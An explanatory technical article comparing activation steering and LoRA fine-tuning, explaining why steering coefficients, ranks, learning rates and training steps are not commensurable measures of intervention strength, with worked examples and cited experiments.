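# Why steering coefficients and fine-tuning steps are not commensurable measures of intervention strength

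## Steering, fine-tuning and the controls that set them

Activation steering and fine-tuning are two ways of changing how a trained language model behaves. Steering adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it generates text. The developer chooses a coefficient that multiplies the vector. Steering leaves the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes, unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further, and the developer chooses the number and size of the training steps and, in the popular variant LoRA, a rank. These quantities have no common unit, which makes it hard to compare the two methods at equal strength.

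### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During training, an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next in real text more probable. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model assigned to each one, so the loss falls as these probabilities rise.

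Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that makes it easy to see where steering and fine-tuning act. The model first turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each made of an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the original token vector plus the output of every layer so far. After the last block, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports steering four models. One of them, Llama 2 7B Chat, has 32 blocks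 and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token position.

Layers add to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer removes it. A vector that a developer adds halfway through the model therefore reaches all later layers and, through them, the output probabilities. A changed weight matrix affects the probabilities the same way, because the altered layer adds something different to the stream.

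### How a steering vector is built

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations (the numbers in the residual stream) at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. Then they multiplied the difference by a coefficient, which they called the "intervention strength", and added the result to the stream while the model processed a new prompt. The unsteered model completed "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model produced a declaration of love.

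A single pair gives a noisy direction. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending in the letter of the answer that shows the target behaviour and once in the letter of the opposite answer. One question, for instance, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Both versions share all their text up to the letter, so subtracting the activations at the letter cancels most of what has to do with the question's topic and wording, and averaging the differences over the whole set reduces the noise that remains. The result equals a difference of two means:

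v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over the examples that show the behaviour and μ₋ the mean over those that show its opposite. Steering then replaces the stream h at the chosen layer with a shifted version, in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*:

h ← h + αv

The number α is the steering coefficient. At α = 0 the model is unmodified, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B Chat with a vector for corrigibility (accepting correction and change by humans). The average probability the model gave to the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at α = 1 and fell to 0.45 at α = −1. The method worked less well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the score at α = 1 was 0.60, slightly below the unsteered 0.63.

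Developers adjust the coefficient most often, but they also choose the layer and the token positions. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, found layer 13 and its neighbours the most effective in the 7-billion-parameter model, and added the vector at all positions after the user's prompt. They kept the coefficients small because larger ones made the generated text worse. More generally, Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that the behaviour does not appear if the coefficient is too small, and that the model's performance collapses if it is too large.

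### Fine-tuning, training steps and LoRA

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of the existing model and repeats one operation, the training step. In a step, the optimiser takes a small batch of examples and computes the loss on them. It then computes the gradient, which records for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version the update is

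W ← W − λ∇L

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and λ the learning rate, a small number that scales the move. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the gradient first, so that each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, a rule of thumb that appears in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. The number of steps follows from the data and the batch size: one pass over 8,000 examples in batches of 16 takes 500 steps.

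Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, 175 billion of them in the case of GPT-3. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper scheme, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W + (s/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank r, a whole number normally far smaller than d or k, and s is a scaling constant. (Hu and colleagues call this constant α, but s avoids confusion with the steering coefficient.) A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold a total of 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. Before training, A is random and B is all zeros, so their product is zero and training starts from the unmodified model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough even in GPT-3, whose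 matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. They included the division by r to reduce the need to retune other settings when the rank changes.

Steering and LoRA fine-tuning follow different procedures, but in *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write both as changes to one formula. A linear layer computes Wh + b, where h is its input and b is a fixed vector, the bias. Steering adds αv to b, which shifts the layer's output by αv whatever the input. LoRA adds (s/r)BA to W, which shifts the output by (s/r)BAh, so the shift depends on the input.

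The resemblance is clearest at rank 1, where B is a single column and A a single row, so BAh is B multiplied by one number, the product of A and h. A rank-1 LoRA is therefore a steering vector whose weight depends on the input, as *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) notes. In that study's experiments, a LoRA of the same size as a set of steering vectors showed no detectable advantage over them, but the models were image and video generators, and language models may differ.

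Steering and fine-tuning are related, but their controls work differently. The steering coefficient α directly multiplies the change. The number of training steps does not appear in the fine-tuning formula, W + (s/r)BA. It sets how long the optimiser adjusts B and A, whose final values also depend on the data, the learning rate and the model.

### Setting, dose, effect, cost and efficiency

The "strength" of an intervention can refer to several quantities, which need separate names. A *setting* is the value a developer gives to a method's control, such as a coefficient of 4 or 500 training steps. The *dose* is how far that value lies along the method's range of settings. The same setting can be a different dose when the ranges differ. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, the largest coefficients that Pinto (2026) applied ranged from 13 on one model to 4,096 on another, so a coefficient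 of 4 can be a substantial dose on one model and a negligible dose on another.

The *effect* is the measured change in the target behaviour relative to the unmodified model. Raj measures it on two-option questions. For each question, he divides the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour by the combined probability of both options. He then averages the results over the questions and subtracts the unsteered average from the steered one. Calculated the same way, the rise in corrigibility from 0.57 to 0.83 is an effect of 0.26.

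The *capability cost* is the loss, relative to the unmodified model, on tasks that the intervention was not meant to change. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) defines it as cap(0) − cap(α*), the accuracy without steering minus the accuracy at the chosen coefficient α*. Raj measures accuracy on three standard tests, MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge for science questions and HellaSwag for common sense about everyday events. He accepts a coefficient only if the loss on each test stays within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty. The measured cost depends on the choice of tests, and some of the interventions he selected under these budgets still damaged abilities that the three tests do not cover.

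*Efficiency* is how little capability a model loses when a method produces a given effect. If two methods each produce an effect of 0.20, and one lowers accuracy by one point while the other lowers it by four, the first is more efficient. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) uses the word differently, to mean the memory and computation a method needs.

### Why anyone compares them

One practical reason is that a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour has to choose a method. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be permanent and general, and steering when it should be local or temporary, since a developer can switch a steering vector off at any time. They also note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and rarely with fine-tuning. The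 methods can also differ in how much computation they need. Panickssery and colleagues took ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one to make a steering vector. A developer can also combine the two methods. For three of the seven behaviours Panickssery and colleagues studied, steering moved the fine-tuned model further in both directions.

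The other reason is scientific, as researchers want to know whether changing a model's weights damages it more than changing its activations does. Turner and colleagues argue for steering partly because fine-tuning has known side effects on a model's overall performance, and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) offers evidence that supports them. The study compared LoRA with a form of steering designed to limit side effects, using each to target truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Given the same small number of examples, LoRA did worse on truthfulness and lost more on four tests of general usefulness. Using equal data makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it does not determine how strongly either method intervenes.

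Steering can also reduce a model's capabilities, and the damage depends on the coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues saw little change in MMLU scores with modest coefficients, whereas Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite earlier work in which large coefficients hurt some models about as much as halving the computation spent on their original training. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight updates to Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and varied a multiplier on each. With all three methods, the tendency towards the target rose at first and then levelled off, while the models' ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer was best near a multiplier of zero and declined as the multiplier grew. A large loss of capability may therefore mean that a method is inefficient, or only that it was applied very strongly.

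Suppose a team wants a chat model to admit more often that it doesn't know an answer. One engineer builds a steering vector and applies it with a coefficient of 4. A colleague trains a LoRA on suitable examples for 500 steps. The steered model then loses six points on a general knowledge test, and the fine-tuned model loses two. The team can conclude that steering does more harm only if coefficient 4 and 500 steps are comparable amounts of intervention, which nobody has checked. The steering may have been close to the strength at which the text becomes incoherent, while the training had barely begun. The team could compare the size of the two changes inside the model, compare how far each shifts the output probabilities, or adjust both methods until they produce the same effect. It would still have to decide which of these, if any, would make coefficient 4 and 500 steps equally strong.

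## What a steering coefficient measures

How strongly a coefficient of 4 steers a model depends on the vector it multiplies, the layer, the model and the token positions where the scaled vector is added. Even when all of these are known, the effect is hard to predict because behaviour does not change in proportion to the coefficient.

### The coefficient and the length of the vector

Steering adds the product αv, and many combinations of α and v give the same product. For any number c other than zero,

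αv = (α/c)(cv)

Adding a vector of length 5 at α = 2 is the same intervention as adding a vector of length 1 in the same direction at α = 10. Both add a vector of length 10, so the model produces the same output. Yet the first vector appears to have five times the potency, meaning the effect per unit of the coefficient. Differences in potency between vectors therefore partly reflect how their makers scaled them.

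The length of a difference of means depends on the data. Raj found that it varies between behaviours and between layers, so he rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length before multiplying them by α. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations also shrinks as the dataset grows. For a "vegan" persona, vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger ones kept improving as the coefficient rose. Bas and Novak attribute this to vectors being more stable when built from more data. But some of the shift may be rescaling, since a shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to change the activations by the same amount.

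Researchers also use different units for α. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), they conventionally report coefficients in raw activation units, so the size of the push depends unpredictably on the vector's length and on the model. Others measure α as a share of the residual stream's length. The choice made a large difference in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which used directions for emotions such as fear to steer a model that handles images and text. These directions had lengths of 33 to 59, compared with about 244 to 391 for the residual stream at the same layers. Defining α = 1 as one full length of the stream would have made the push about seven times larger than any contrast in the data.

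When all steering vectors have the same length, equal coefficients add vectors of equal size, but the effects can still differ widely with direction. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic or Peacekeeper reduce sycophancy. Their score is the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer, and Gemma 2 27B averaged 1.01 without steering. They added unit vectors at one layer with α = 2,000. The Skeptic vector lowered the score by 0.71 and the Judge vector by 0.56, but the Peacekeeper vector lowered it by only 0.05 and the Pacifist vector raised it by 0.10. Ten random unit vectors with the same coefficient lowered it by 0.15 on average.

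### Layers and models

The residual stream vector usually gets longer with depth. A steering vector of length 20 is a large addition to a stream of length 50 but a small one to a stream of length 500. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this growth in Gemma 2 2B and uses it to explain why identical coefficients have different effects at different layers. Large coefficients reduced the model's MMLU accuracy most at early layers.

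Even when a method multiplies the coefficient by the length of the stream, the same coefficient can apply different amounts of force at different layers. In a 2-billion-parameter model tested in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), this length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The same list of coefficients therefore applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24, and the output became incoherent. But at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, most of the directions needed coefficients larger than any on the list.

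Within a single layer of one model, α is a more dependable measure of strength across prompts. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the last token's activation in 5,918 question-answer pairs. Beyond the first three layers, the standard deviation of the activation's length was at most 8.5 per cent of the mean in the four main models, and at most 14.6 per cent in all eight. A vector added with a fixed α therefore makes up roughly the same share of the stream from one prompt to the next.

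Models differ far more than prompts do. *Steering Under Compression* used unit vectors to make four models' reasoning longer or shorter. It applied the vectors halfway through each model's layers, at the last token position, and counted a reply as a failure if it became repetitive or had not ended after 2,048 tokens. The table gives the average norm of the residual stream at the steered layer and the coefficients at which the output stayed intact.

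| Model | Steered layer | Length of residual stream | Range of α with intact output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 32 | 9.4 | −6 to +8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 16 of 32 | 10.4 | −4 to +4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 of 28 | 267.1 | −40 to +40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21 of 42 | 403.3 | −200 to +200 |

The largest safe coefficient for Mistral is 4, which is a tenth of the limit for Qwen and a fiftieth of the limit for Gemma. The length of the stream explains much of this difference, but not all of it. Dividing α by that length brings the four models' safe ranges closer together without making them equal, and Mistral has a narrower range than Llama even though its stream is slightly longer. The limits are also approximate, because the study tested only some values of α. Qwen's replies were intact at 40 and failing at 60, so its real limit lies somewhere between. A vector for another behaviour might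 have different limits.

The sycophancy experiments used even larger coefficients. Kelkar and colleagues tried values up to ±5,000 on Gemma 2 27B and ±500 on Qwen 3 32B, and settled on about 2,000 and 200 for most vectors. They set this tenfold difference by hand after observing where each model's output broke down. In one test, a random vector with a coefficient of 2,000, left over from the Gemma configuration, made Qwen give repetitive non-answers to all 16 factual prompts. For two of the roles, Scientist and Contrarian, the sign that reduced sycophancy also differed between the models. Gemma became less sycophantic when steered towards these roles, and Qwen when steered away from them.

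*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used steering coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. Longer residual stream vectors in the Gemma model seem a more likely cause of this gap than different conventions for the length of the steering directions, to which the study mainly attributes it. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. The study's formula first divides each direction by its own length, which should cancel any difference in those conventions.

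### Token positions and prompts

The effect of a coefficient also depends on how many token positions receive the vector. In *Steering Under Compression*, steering only the last position left MMLU accuracy flat over the whole range of coefficients, but steering every position reduced it from 0.80 to 0.36.

On MMLU, the model answers each multiple-choice question in a single pass, so steering the last position adds the vector only once. When a model writes out a solution, each new token becomes the last position, and the software adds the vector again every time. Because the test applied so little steering, the flat MMLU score did not show that steering was harmless. The study therefore switched to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and let the model write up to 512 tokens per answer.

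Researchers differ in which token positions they steer. Panickssery and colleagues steered all positions after the user's prompt, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered all positions in the prompt, and Kelkar and colleagues steered every position. The same coefficient would mean something different in each set-up, even with the same model, vector and layer.

The effect of a steering coefficient also depends on the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes steering vectors that have the desired effect on average but have no effect, or the opposite one, on some inputs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) offers a geometric explanation, in which a model represents many concepts as overlapping directions and the ideal steering direction differs from input to input. A vector averaged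 over many examples deviates from this ideal. The deviation helps if the target concept dominates it and hinders if other concepts do. The paper argues that one can estimate the size of the deviation in advance but not whether it will help. One can therefore infer little about the effect on a particular prompt from the average effect at α = 4.

### What happens as α grows

Suppose only α changes, while the vector, layer, model and positions stay fixed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived what should follow, starting with a simple model that has no attention or MLP layers. In this model, each context (the text so far) has its own vector h, which a matrix W turns directly into a score for each token.

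The paper makes two main assumptions. The first is that each token belongs to exactly one concept, each context contains tokens of only one concept, and a token is more probable when the context shares its concept, with nothing else about the context affecting its probability. The second is that training was perfect, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. The paper acknowledges that the first assumption is unrealistic, because real contexts mix concepts and an abstract concept rarely corresponds to a fixed set of words.

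In this model the steered scores are Wh + αWv, so steering changes each token's score by an amount proportional to α. Softmax converts an addition to a score into a multiplication of the probability, which gives

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the unsteered probability of token z, and the sum over all tokens z′ makes the probabilities add up to 1. M(z), the token's log-odds, is the average of log p(z) over contexts that show the target concept minus its average over contexts that do not. It is positive for exactly the tokens that belong to the target concept.

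A small example shows the consequences. Imagine a vocabulary of four words, of which "joyful" and "glad" belong to the concept of joy and "sad" and "gloomy" to its opposite. In sad contexts the model gives "joyful" a probability of 2 per cent, "glad" 18 per cent, and the other two words 40 per cent each. In happy contexts the figures are 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent. Each unit of α then multiplies the weight of "joyful" by 10 and that of "glad" by 3.3, and divides the weights of the other two by 4. Steering a sad context towards joy gives these probabilities:

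| α | "joyful" | "glad" | Both joy words | "sad" or "gloomy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 49% | 49% | 99% | 1% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The probability of "glad" rises and then falls as α increases, even though "glad" belongs to the target concept. A token gains probability only while its log-odds are above the average for the current distribution. Steering keeps raising that average by moving probability towards tokens with high log-odds, and eventually the average exceeds the log-odds of "glad". Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens follow this pattern, except those with the highest log-odds, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens inside it, so there is a middle range where the model favours the concept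 but can still produce a variety of words. The positions of the peaks depend on the context, so the best coefficient may differ between prompts.

The concept's total probability follows a simpler, S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve, rising as α increases. In the example, raising α from 1 to 2 adds 19 percentage points, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds about one.

The theory also predicts the cost of steering, measured as the increase in cross-entropy loss over the training data. For α close to zero,

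ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ α² Σ π_j Var_j(M)

where π_j is the share of context j in the data and Var_j(M) is the variance of the log-odds among the tokens the model predicts in that context. The formula has no term in plain α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss, so a small push in either direction makes it worse. Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples this cost. A real model is not exactly at the minimum, so the rule can hold only approximately.

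The quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely in a real transformer, because a transformer normalises the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size before each layer and again before the final matrix. The simple model leaves out this step, which makes the stream's direction matter much more than its length. If a steering vector is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, adding it with α = 1 turns the stream by 45 degrees, and α = 2 turns it by 63 degrees. Going from α = 10 to α = 20 only increases the turn from 84 to 87 degrees. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a transformer steered at every position, the scores approach a limit that depends on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt. The loss therefore reaches a plateau.

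They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on twelve concepts. The rise and fall of token probabilities appeared across the models, but at early layers the tokens that rose often had little to do with the concept. As predicted, the loss on a million tokens of web text formed a U shape around α = 0 and flattened at large coefficients.

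The predicted S-shaped curve for concepts fitted the data less well, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as only partially verified. They generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every coefficient and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether the concept was present. The curves were cleaner for easy concepts such as joy than for lying, and less consistent in Llama 2. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed much of the first rise.

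Under the original instructions, any word linked to the concept counted, even in nonsensical text, so the measured probability could stay high after the output had become useless. This may explain why Bas and Novak found a differently shaped curve. They had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each reply expressed a trait, and the ratings rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout as the coefficient increased. Ratings for personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception declined at relatively small coefficients, whereas some style and formatting traits benefited from stronger steering.

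Reasoning length responds differently again, and a negative coefficient does not simply reverse the effect of a positive one. In *Steering Under Compression*, raising α from 0 to 40 gradually lengthened Qwen's typical reply from 203 to 258 tokens. At larger coefficients, replies ran on towards the length limit, and eventually none ended properly. Negative coefficients shortened replies by at most 12 to 30 per cent, depending on the model, before the models began to return empty ones. The percentages are rough because the study used only about ten prompts per coefficient, but the change to empty replies was abrupt in all four models.

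Doubling α always doubles the length of the added vector, but it need not double the effect or the loss of capability. Near zero, doubling α may quadruple the increase in cross-entropy, while at the plateau it may change almost nothing. Close to the point of collapse, even a small increase in α can ruin the output.

### Steering methods with other controls

Some steering methods have no single α in this sense, because the multiple of the steering vector they add varies from token to token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests two of them. Both measure how far each token's activation lies along the steering direction and leave it unchanged if it is past a boundary. One method moves the remaining activations to a chosen target value. If the target is 6, an activation at 1 moves by 5 and an activation at −2 moves by 8. The other method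 reflects the remaining activations across the boundary, so those farther from it move more.

Other methods use an interpolation weight or an angle. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compared several such methods with additive steering. For the additive methods, it defined α as a fraction of each activation's length and tried values from 0 to 1. SEA and Linear-AcT instead compute an edited version of the activation and mix it with the original. Their control is the weight of the edited version, so 0 means no change and 1 means complete replacement. A weight of 0.5 moves the activation halfway to the edited version, but that distance depends on the edit.

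Angular Steering instead rotates the activation within a fixed plane, changing only the part of the activation that lies in that plane. If that part has length ρ, rotating it by an angle θ moves the activation a distance of 2ρ sin(θ/2). This distance grows until θ reaches 180 degrees, then shrinks to zero at 360 degrees. A larger angle can therefore move the activation less, whereas a larger positive α with a fixed vector always moves it further.

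Xenos and colleagues conclude that methods such as Linear-AcT and Angular Steering have no control directly comparable to α. They tuned each method separately for the best score. For truthfulness in Llama 3.1 8B, they did this on each of two halves of the data. On both halves they selected α = 0.7 for ordinary difference-of-means steering and a weight of 1 for Linear-AcT. For Angular Steering they selected 300 degrees on one half and 50 degrees on the other.

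## What LoRA rank, learning rate and training steps measure

Fine-tuning has no single control that corresponds to α. LoRA rank limits which weight changes are possible, the learning rate sets the size of each step, and the number of steps sets how long training lasts. None of them measures how much the fine-tuned model differs from the original.

### Rank and the size of an update

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can push its output. In a LoRA, the product BA turns an input h into a combination of the r columns of B, so its rank is at most r. Multiplying BA by a constant stretches or shrinks these combinations, but it adds no new direction and, unless the constant is zero, removes none:

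rank(cBA) = rank(BA) for every c ≠ 0

The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, because its second row is twice the first. Multiplying it by 100 gives the rows (100, 200) and (200, 400), and the rank is still 1. The matrix with rows (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001) has rank 2, although its entries are tiny. A rank-1 adapter can therefore change the weights far more than a rank-32 adapter.

Developers sometimes give a lower-rank adapter both a larger scaling factor and a higher learning rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes two ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. One used a single rank-1 adapter with a scaling constant s of 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The other used rank-32 adapters in many parts of the model, with s = 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The scaling factor s/r, which multiplies BA, is therefore 256 in the first case and 2 in the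 second.

Rank affects how much an adapter can learn. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 and found that the low-rank ones kept up with the others at first, then fell behind after a number of steps that depended on the rank. But a higher rank only raises the limit on what an adapter can learn, and training may not reach that limit. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a LoRA with a constant s may settle on a low-rank solution even when r is large. The choice of layers matters too. In the Thinking Machines experiments, rank-256 adapters on the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP layers, although both sets had about 250 million parameters.

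### How far the weights can move

Because an Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, T steps at learning rate λ allow each trained weight to move by a total of about Tλ. This makes some very different settings equivalent in one respect:

100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01

The second run would look ten times as strong as the first if a report gave only the number of steps, and a tenth as strong if it gave only the learning rate.

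The product Tλ is an upper limit on how far a weight can move, and the actual displacement may be much smaller. If a weight rises in 600 of the 1,000 steps and falls in the other 400, its net movement is 200 steps, or 0.002. A weight that moves the same way in all 100 steps of the shorter run moves the full 0.01. The two runs also use different amounts of data, and the longer one recomputes its gradient ten times as often, so they may produce different models.

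In a LoRA, the limit applies to the entries of A and B, but the model uses their product. Thinking Machines gave A random initial entries on a scale of 1/√k, where k is the number of columns in the original matrix. For k = 4,096 this is about 0.016, so a movement of 0.01 is large compared with A's initial values. B starts at zero. Suppose that A and B are single numbers and every step raises both by the full learning rate. After a total movement of 0.01, B is 0.01, A is 0.026 and their product is 0.00026. After twice as many steps, B is 0.02, A is 0.036 and their product is 0.00072, so doubling the number of steps nearly triples the change to the model.

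Thinking Machines describes this as a hidden schedule. Changes to A have almost no effect while B is close to zero, but their effect grows as B gets larger. The effective learning rate therefore rises during training even when the developer keeps the nominal rate constant, so short runs need a higher rate. The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in long runs and, on preliminary evidence, closer to 15 times in runs of fewer than about 100 steps.

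Like the steering coefficient, the learning rate can take different values for the same intervention. Suppose a developer doubles the learning rate, doubles the initial entries of A and divides s by four. A and B are then twice as large throughout training, so their product is four times as large, and the smaller s cancels this increase. Thinking Machines shows that the two runs are identical with an idealised version of Adam, so learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002 can produce the same training run.

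Even with s fixed, the effect of a step depends on how the current product is divided between B and A. If both are 1, raising each by 0.01 changes the product from 1 to 1.0201. If B is 2 and A is 0.5, the same step changes it from 1 to 1.0251. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) points out that most optimisers have this defect when applied to LoRA, and proposes one that does not. With it, Gemma 7B reached 55.5 per cent accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 48.4 per cent with Adam.

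### What else changes a training step

The reported learning rate is often only the peak of a schedule. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, raised the rate steadily over the first 5 per cent of the steps and then lowered it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The average rate on this schedule is about 55 per cent of the peak. With a peak of 0.0001, each weight can move by about 0.055 over 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 at a constant rate, which Thinking Machines used. The first 500 steps of a 1,000-step schedule also allow about one and a half times as much movement as a complete 500-step schedule, because the rate falls to its minimum by the end of the shorter schedule.

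With a fixed dataset, larger batches mean fewer steps. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 mathematics examples at a learning rate of 0.00005. One pass takes 6,250 steps with batches of 16 and 391 with batches of 256. Accuracy on GSM8K changed little between batch sizes of 16 and 64, but raising the batch size to 256 reduced it from 72.7 to 65.3 per cent, a drop they attribute to the smaller number of steps.

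A larger batch also averages out more gradient noise, so successive steps cancel each other less and the model can be trained at a higher learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) varied batch size and learning rate while training rank-128 LoRAs on 100,000 mathematics examples. Its results for Gemma 3 1B show how much the effect of a learning rate depends on batch size.

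| Batch size | Best learning rate | Accuracy at the best rate | Accuracy at a rate of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0002 | 20.0% | 1.5% |
| 64 | 0.00063 | 20.5% | 13.3% |
| 128 | 0.0011 | 20.3% | 17.0% |

A learning rate of 0.002 almost destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems at the smallest batch size, but lowered accuracy by only about three points at the largest. The best accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases.

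What a model learns from a training step depends on the loss and the data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict every token of an example answer. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward, typically for a correct result. Thinking Machines estimates that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms extract about one bit of information from each answer, however long it is, whereas supervised training can extract information from every token. The model may therefore learn very different amounts from two steps with the same learning rate and batch size. Chen and colleagues also found that a learning rate below the optimum only slowed supervised training, but substantially reduced the final reward in reinforcement learning.

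Even within a single run, some steps lower the loss more than others. In supervised experiments by Thinking Machines, the loss of full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, the hundredth step lowers the loss about ten times as much as the thousandth. The loss is also only a proxy for the behaviour a developer wants to change, which may shift earlier or later than the loss does.

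### How the best learning rate depends on rank

Many developers change the rank without changing the learning rate. Whether this keeps the step size constant depends on the multiplier in front of BA. The original formula uses s/r, but according to Chen and colleagues, some implementations divide by √r instead, and recent ones increasingly use a constant.

The product BA is a sum of r terms, each a column of B times the matching row of A. All the terms start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each of them by the same expected amount, and the total change would grow with r. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, whose expected change does not depend on the rank. Thinking Machines found that the learning curves for different ranks were so close early in training that the team suspected a bug was making the software ignore the rank.

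Later in training, the ranks diverge somewhat. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with many learning rates at each rank to find the best one, using an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512, and it was lower at rank 1.

Chen and colleagues derived what happens with other multipliers. They replaced Adam with a simpler rule that moves every weight by exactly λ, up or down, and considered a single layer of width n with B starting at zero. If m is the multiplier in front of BA, the change in the layer's output per step then grows in proportion to

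λ² m r n

once both matrices are moving. Keeping this quantity constant requires a learning rate proportional to 1/√(mrn). With m = 1/r, the rank cancels out, in agreement with the Thinking Machines result. With a constant m, the learning rate must fall as 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank means halving the rate. A developer who goes from rank 8 to rank 32 without retuning would make each step's effect on the output about four times as large under a constant multiplier, and would leave it about the same under 1/r.

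The theory describes the limit of very wide layers and high ranks, so Chen and colleagues tested it on real models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 3B and a model that handles images and text. They tried learning rates spaced a factor of two apart. With a constant multiplier, the best learning rate fell as the rank rose, mostly at the predicted pace, although ranks 16 and 64 had the same best rate on Qwen2.5. With a multiplier of 1/r, the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other.

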